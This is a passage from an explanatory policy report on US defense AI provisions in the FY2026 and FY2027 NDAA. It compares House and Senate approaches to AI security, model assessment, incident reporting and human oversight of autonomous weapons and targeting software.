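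Most of the changes are to the committee's duties. Rounds's bill defined AGI and called for a strategy to adopt it, including ways to finance it through loans or purchase commitments. The final version leaves AGI undefined and drops the list of financing methods. It also calls for a policy on governing systems more advanced than any that exist, and for guardrails that keep "appropriate human decision making." The committee must consider how commanders would override an AI system and meet at least every three months. These additions are closer to Mitre's warnings than the original bill was. It is unclear who made them. Roger Wicker, the Senate committee's chairman, brought a version with extra provisions to the floor, and leaders of the two committees then negotiated the final text, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 NDAA*.

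Rounds therefore has a strong claim to credit for the steering committee. Mitre's claim is weaker because Rounds had other reasons to think about AGI. In May 2024, a group that included Rounds and Schumer had published a plan asking Senate committees to define AGI and assess its risks.

### The other FY2026 provisions

The public record is less helpful on who wrote the act's other main AI sections.

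| Section | What it orders | Closest earlier text | Due in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1512 | Department-wide policy on AI security | Bacon's CITI print, under the same title | Policy by June 16; report by August 31 |
| 1513 | Security rules for AI contractors | Senate committee's bill | Status update by June 16 |
| 1533 | Team and framework for assessing AI models | Senate committee's bill | Team by June 1 |
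| 1534 | Task force on AI "sandboxes" | Senate committee's bill | Task force by April 1; briefing by August 1 |
| 1535 | Steering committee on advanced AI | Rounds's S. 2604 | Committee by April 1 |

The law firm Mintz (2025) described the contractor framework, the assessment team and the sandboxes in the Senate committee's text that July. The committee did not say which senators wrote these provisions. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy organization, says it pushed directly for section 1513 of the act.

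Bacon's contribution is easier to trace. His panel's draft, in the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 3838*, proposed adding AI content to the department's annual cybersecurity training, and that proposal became section 1515 of the act. The draft also proposed using commercial AI to improve ground vehicle maintenance, and the act includes a similar pilot program. Another section aimed to speed up approval to run software on the department's networks, and section 1521 sets deadlines for that process. The draft would also have authorized up to 12 generative AI projects, but the AI sections of the act's cyberspace title do not include them. Overall, the draft did more to help the department use AI than to establish oversight of it.

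Section 1512 kept the title of a section in Bacon's draft but seems to have changed in substance. The committee's summary of the draft described a requirement for a software bill of materials, which lists a program's components. U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025) instead requires a policy for protecting AI throughout its working life against threats such as model theft or instructions hidden in a model's input data. The accompanying report must cover staff use of unauthorized AI tools.

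U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) extends security requirements to companies that build, run or store AI for the department. It requires protection for the most capable systems similar to that of national security systems, the government's most sensitive networks. The secretary must change the procurement rules "or take other similar action" to bind contractors. He must also weigh the security benefits against the risk of slowing AI development. The section sets a deadline for the status update but not for the framework, so a department that dislikes the requirement could delay it.

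Section 1533 is the most ambitious of these provisions. The CDAO leads a team that has until June 1, 2027 to write standards for testing and documenting AI models, including compliance with ethical principles. The department must then assess every "major" AI system by January 1, 2028. To count as major under U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (2025), a system must meet three conditions:

1. It is part of, or materially affects, an information system that the government rates as high-impact or whose compromise would do serious harm.
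2. At least 500 people in the department use it each year.
3. It supports military operations, training or planning, or the department's administrative work.

Systems still in research or testing are exempt. The threshold easily covers the department's best-known AI tools. Cameron Stanley, the current CDAO, told Bacon's subcommittee in May 2026 that the Maven targeting system had more than 50,000 users and that GenAI.mil, the department's chatbot platform, had more than 1.2 million (Stanley 2026, *Written Statement for the Record*). But a targeting program that 200 specialists use would fall outside the mandatory assessments, however dangerous its mistakes. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) make this objection in *The NDAA*, and it is a good one, because the number of users is a poor guide to how much harm a weapon can do.

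Section 1534, the most modest, covers sandboxes, which are secure, isolated computing environments where staff can try out AI without affecting working systems. The task force has to make them usable by people with little technical skill as well as by experts. That seems sensible for a department that wants most of its staff to use AI, though the section gives less detail on how a successful experiment gets into regular use.

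### Deadlines and oversight

Basumallik and colleagues also point out that the steering committee has no staff or budget of its own. Its members are among the busiest officials in the Pentagon and could meet as few as three or four times before the report is due. They could easily leave the work to subordinates. The schedule for assessing models is slow, given that developers release new ones many times a year. In June 2026 President Trump gave the department 120 days to review its purchasing so it could adopt the most advanced models quickly. That review was due about eight months before the assessment framework.

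Congress kept some ways to apply pressure. The steering committee must publish the unclassified part of its report, and the department must brief Congress within 30 days of completing each stage of section 1533. Because that deadline runs from completion, a department that never set up the assessment team would not owe Congress the briefing for that stage. Section 1509 of the same act limits money for a command-and-control program until the secretary delivers a plan for it. Congress could have enforced the AI deadlines in a similar way, but the sections on the assessment team and steering committee have no such condition.

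Members of Congress are left with hearings and letters. In March 2026 Senator Jim Banks wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about the steering committee and asked for a staff briefing within 60 days, according to his office's *Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon's U.S.—China AI Strategy as Tech Rivalry Intensifies* (2026). Bacon and Khanna had an opportunity to question Stanley when he testified that May, six weeks after the deadlines for the steering committee and the sandbox task force. His written statement described seven fast-moving AI projects and 60,000 AI agents, but did not mention either body or the assessment team due two weeks later.

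There is little public information on whether the department met the 2026 deadlines. Basumallik and colleagues found no public sign by the end of June that the steering committee existed, though the department had no duty to announce it. The department could also have sent Congress the policy, updates and briefings due over the summer without publishing them. More is known about staffing. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reported a GAO finding that, as of February 2026, the office responsible for overseeing the responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten positions. In October, senators from both parties proposed further reporting on the commercial AI models the department uses, according to *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026). The first deadline the public can easily check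 is January 31, 2027, when the steering committee's report is due.

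## The 2026 contest over rules for autonomous weapons

Until 2026 Congress left the rules on autonomous weapons to the Defense Department. The department issued its policy, Directive 3000.09, in 2012 and revised it in 2023. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. Its central rule is that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force."

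The directive does not require a human to approve every strike. A commander who sends a weapon into a given area for a given time, with a sound idea of what it will attack there, may have exercised enough judgment even if nobody chose the individual targets. The directive sets no minimum level of judgment and bans no class of weapon. Instead, it requires senior officials to review and approve most new autonomous weapons before development and again before the armed forces use them, though the deputy secretary can waive the review when the military need is urgent. Some weapons are exempt, such as supervised systems that shoot down incoming missiles. Software that only recommends targets to an officer does not need the review either.

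Congress began with reporting requirements, which do not limit what the department may build or use. The FY2024 act requires the department to tell the defense committees when it changes the directive. The FY2025 act added a yearly report on the lethal autonomous weapons the department approves and deploys, and section 1061 of the FY2026 act requires notice of waivers.

### What changed in 2026

In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that the department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use" of the models. Anthropic, whose Claude models the military was using, refused to drop its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The department declared the company a supply chain risk, a label that can shut a firm out of defense work, and Anthropic sued. At the height of the dispute, the leaders of the Senate Armed Services Committee, Roger Wicker and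 Jack Reed, joined the leaders of the defense appropriations panel, Mitch McConnell and Chris Coons, in writing privately to both sides to urge a settlement.

Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, made the department's case in public and testified before Don Bacon's CITI subcommittee in 2026. He argued mainly that the law and the department's own policies already ruled out the uses Anthropic feared, so the military did not need a supplier to forbid them.

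Two later events made that argument harder to accept. The war with Iran began at the end of February, and American forces used AI software to help find and choose targets. Then in June President Trump ordered the department to rewrite Directive 3000.09 within 90 days. The directive was supposed to reassure Anthropic, but the officials it bound could now change it. The deadline fell around September, and it is unclear whether the department met it. The FY2024 act requires the department to notify the committees of a change, but not the public.

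### Bacon's mark

The House text came before the president's order. Mike Rogers and Adam Smith, the chairman and ranking member of the full committee, released the subcommittee prints on May 26, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026). The CITI print, in the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, has three relevant sections.

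Section 1513 would give the department a year to update its policies on autonomous weapons, including the directive. It would also extend those policies to AI that supports or recommends decisions about using force. The section lists operational planning, target development, "weaponeering" (matching a munition to a target) and engagement recommendation. This extension is the most important idea in the mark because much military AI now supports or recommends such decisions, and the directive's senior review doesn't cover it.

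The section is much less definite about what the new policy must contain. It lists eight elements, including criteria for sorting systems into categories, ways for operators to override them, and testing in proportion to the risk. But it calls for "appropriate" auditability and "combat-effective" requirements for intervention, and the department would decide what those words mean. One element is a procedure for fielding systems rapidly after their software or data changes. Under the section, nothing would have to stop while the department writes the policy. Congress would get an interim report after 180 days and then a report every six months through 2032, covering which systems the department had approved, restricted or suspended. Those reports might be more useful than the policy to members who have struggled to learn what the department uses.

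Section 1501 is stricter. It would set up a program for reporting AI incidents, modeled on safety reporting systems in other fields. Incidents include cases where a system causes unintended harm, operates outside its approved limits, or behaves in a way that could foreseeably have caused serious harm. Service members, civilian staff and contractors could report in good faith without punishment. If the responsible official decided an incident needed a department-wide response, the department would have to confirm that its fixes were in place before it continued using the system. The official could avoid this requirement by putting the incident in a lower category, so the rule depends heavily on their independence, but the section doesn't specify which office they should come from.

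Section 1512 would require the CDAO, the department's chief AI official, to create a process for putting new AI models on department-wide platforms, with the goal of doing so within 30 days of a model's public release. The goal is not a binding deadline, and the section covers shared platforms rather than weapons. It also requires security testing and compliance with existing evaluation rules, but its list of earlier laws to coordinate with leaves out the model assessments that the FY2026 act requires.

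Together, the three sections suggest that Bacon wanted the department to move quickly and to tell Congress when something went wrong. Ro Khanna's part is harder to identify because the print does not credit individual members. The full committee added language on human command responsibility. It approved the bill late on June 4 after heated debates about the Iran war and Pentagon purchasing, according to Roll Call's *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee* (2026).

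### The Senate committee's text

Six days later the Senate committee finished a bill that would put much more of the directive into law. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) lists what a system would have to do:

- let human operators supervise it, and intervene or end its operation
- include a fail-safe that allows manual control
- give its controllers enough data to monitor it
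- keep records of the data and logic it used to select targets
- comply with international law, the rules of engagement and department policy

The director of operational test and evaluation, who runs the Pentagon's independent testing office, would have to check that systems work in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. A repository would track failures, unintended behavior and near misses. The text would also ban the use of AI or autonomy in any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

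Most of this follows a bill that Reed and Coons introduced on June 8, two days before the committee finished. The Republican majority accepted it into the base text, the draft from which the committee works. Because the dates were so close, staff had probably agreed on most of the wording before the bill appeared. Large parts came from another bill, *S. 4682* (U.S. Senate, 2026), which Mark Kelly of Arizona had introduced on June 4. The committee's requirement that commanders be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility" over the use of force echoes that bill's short title, the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026). Kelly's home-state press credited him with adding the provision (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*), and the legislative record supports this.

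None of these three senators led a technology subcommittee in 2026, although Kelly had chaired Emerging Threats. Mike Rounds, Jacky Rosen and Joni Ernst sat on the committee that approved the text, but the committee marked it up in closed session, and no part of the text can be traced to any of them.

The AI Guardrails Act, proposed by Elissa Slotkin, the ranking member on Emerging Threats, would ban autonomous weapons from killing without human authorization. It would also ban AI from launching nuclear weapons or conducting mass surveillance of Americans. The committee instead chose to require human judgment, a looser standard than authorization, which requires a person to say yes. The committee's text was also less specific about domestic surveillance than the other Democratic senators' proposals, according to the Arms Control Association, and it left out Kirsten Gillibrand's proposed ban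 on using AI to target nuclear weapons.

### Inside the Reed and Coons bill

The source bill would leave the department considerable room. The first policy stated in the U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026) is to "maximize uses" of autonomy and AI, subject to continuous and rigorous human oversight. The bill then sorts weapons into two "levels of human judgment," but defines those levels by risk. A weapon is Level 1 if its failure would pose little or no risk to human life or safety, and Level 2 if the risk would be moderate or high. The review provisions do not specify how much human judgment each level requires.

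The bill's review would be stronger than the directive's in some ways. Approval would expire after three years, and older weapons that had passed or escaped review under the directive would have to go through the new one. But while the directive divides approval among several senior officials, including the under secretary for policy, the bill would give the job to the under secretary for research and engineering, who would consult the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs before a weapon is fielded. Michael holds that post, and his office is also responsible for getting new technology to the armed forces quickly.

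The bill requires staff to monitor autonomous weapons consistently once they are in use, which the directive does not. The secretary could exempt a weapon that no human continuously monitors if he found it safer and more reliable than supervised alternatives. He would have to notify the defense committees, and any one of them could block the exemption by objecting within 30 days. That looks like a legislative veto, which the Supreme Court struck down in *INS v. Chadha* in 1983, so a future secretary might well ignore an objection.

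The bans are also narrower than they appear. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) links the committee's draft to the Anthropic dispute, which involved the same subjects. The draft bans lethal force by AI only "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment." This is the directive's standard, and the directive permits autonomous weapons, whereas Anthropic had refused to support fully autonomous ones. The surveillance ban in the Reed and Coons bill requires a warrant for tracking people in the United States but exempts activities that comply with applicable law, so it might forbid very little that was legal before.

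### An example: software that recommends targets

Suppose an Army headquarters uses an AI tool that searches drone video and other intelligence, ranks possible targets and shows them to an officer, who decides whether to attack. The table compares the CITI mark with the Senate committee's text. Where necessary, it fills in the committee's text from the Reed and Coons bill, which that text largely follows.

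| Question | House CITI mark | Senate approach |
|---|---|---|
| Is the tool covered? | Yes, as a system for "engagement recommendation" | Probably, as an "artificial intelligence capability" |
| Who approves it? | Whoever the department's new policy names | The under secretary for research and engineering, before prototyping and before fielding |
| What comes before use? | Testing and training in proportion to the risk, as the department defines it | Legal review, realistic testing, trained users and a plan for monitoring |
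| What records are needed? | "Appropriate" auditability and traceability | The data and logic behind target selection |
| What does Congress receive? | A report every six months through 2032 | An annual report until 2037 |

Suppose the tool recommends a building that is now a clinic but that its old map data shows as a warehouse. The officer notices the error and rejects the recommendation. Under the House mark, staff would have to report this even though nobody fired, because the error could foreseeably have caused serious harm. The Senate's repository would also record near misses. If the officer had not noticed, the Senate's record of the tool's data and logic would help investigators find out why the tool recommended the building. The House mark would produce a comparable record only if the department's policy required one.

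The Senate bill from Reed and Coons has stricter requirements than the House mark, but it may not cover targeting software. One of its exceptions is for autonomous or semi-autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems." The exceptions are supposed to be categories of autonomous weapons, so this one makes little sense as written, but a department lawyer could still argue that it exempts targeting software from review. The House mark clearly covers such software. The best law would combine the House mark's coverage with the Senate bill's requirements.

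Neither the House mark nor the review provisions in the Reed and Coons bill would set a minimum time for the officer to spend on each recommendation. An officer who approves hundreds a day, with a few seconds for each, is formally in control but may have little chance of noticing that a recommended target is a clinic.

### Law or policy

Supporters of flexibility have a reasonable case. A missile defense system can't wait for a person to approve each interception, and a drone that loses its radio link either acts alone or becomes useless. Reed and Coons accepted part of this argument by exempting supervised defenses against fast or massed attacks. The technology also changes faster than Congress legislates. The department can correct a badly drafted definition in a directive within months, but one in a statute may last for years.

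The main argument for binding rules is that the executive branch could not change them alone. The Center for American Progress's *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urges Congress to use the FY2027 bill to make the department protect safety, ethics and its legal obligations. A directive can do that only while the department's leaders want it to. The June order is the best evidence for this view, because it showed that a president could reopen the policy with a memorandum. If Congress had already put the review into law, the department could have rewritten the directive but would still have had to carry out the review.

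But writing the present standard into law would not make it clear. Paul Lushenko, one of the experts Small Wars Journal (2026) interviewed, pointed out that "appropriate human judgment" is open to interpretation, especially if designers can claim to have built the checks into the weapon. Another, Jovana Davidovic of the University of Iowa, said that developers' decisions matter more as a system becomes more autonomous, which is a good argument for reviewing designs early, as the Senate text would. A third, Tsotniashvili, thought the directive needed to become law but wanted more specific rules, so that oversight would be "meaningful rather than ceremonial."

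Advocates were more pleased with the draft than the experts were. In *Senate NDAA Draft Strengthens Human Oversight of Autonomous Weapons*, Rocco welcomed its reviews, privacy assessments and incident repository on behalf of Americans for Responsible Innovation. The Senate committee proposed giving this work to the operational testing office, which would need staff to do it, but the administration had proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds the same year. The committee also wanted a much larger force of these weapons, and Section 917 of its bill, *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), would create a separate military command for robotic and autonomous systems.

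The argument for a statute seems stronger, provided the statute covers targeting software and leaves technical standards to the department. The exceptions in the Reed and Coons bill already deal with the most convincing military objection. The objection that a statute would slow fielding is weaker, because a weapon that fails in combat also causes delays.

### The wait for a compromise

The House passed its bill on July 22 by 216 votes to 212, largely along party lines (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). In their *House Armed Services Committee Minority Summary* weeks earlier, Democrats had praised the committee's version as a continuation of "strong bipartisan work," but that bipartisanship did not last until the floor vote.

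The bill stalled in the Senate. On July 23 its managers withdrew the motion to begin debate, according to BillTrack50, and the full Senate had still not passed it in mid-October. In three of the previous five years, the Senate never passed its own version, and negotiators worked from the committee's bill instead. The 2026 delay meant that senators outside the committee had no chance to amend the AI sections on the floor.

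It probably helped Reed, who has a seat in the final negotiation and whose bill supplied most of the Senate's AI language. Republicans would also need Democratic votes to pass the final bill in the Senate. But the administration had resisted outside limits on the military's use of AI all year, and the House had offered a milder alternative.

By December 4 the negotiators had not released the compromise text, so it was not yet public which AI provisions had survived. Faisal, relaying a Bloomberg report, wrote that the text could come out within days. Incident reporting looked the most likely to have survived, since both committees had proposed a version of it. The hardest choice was between the House's order to update the directive and the Senate's plan to write the directive's main rules into law. Negotiators could keep the House's one-year deadline and add some of the Senate's requirements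 as minimum standards for the new policy. Both committees could then claim a success, and the department would write the rest of the policy.
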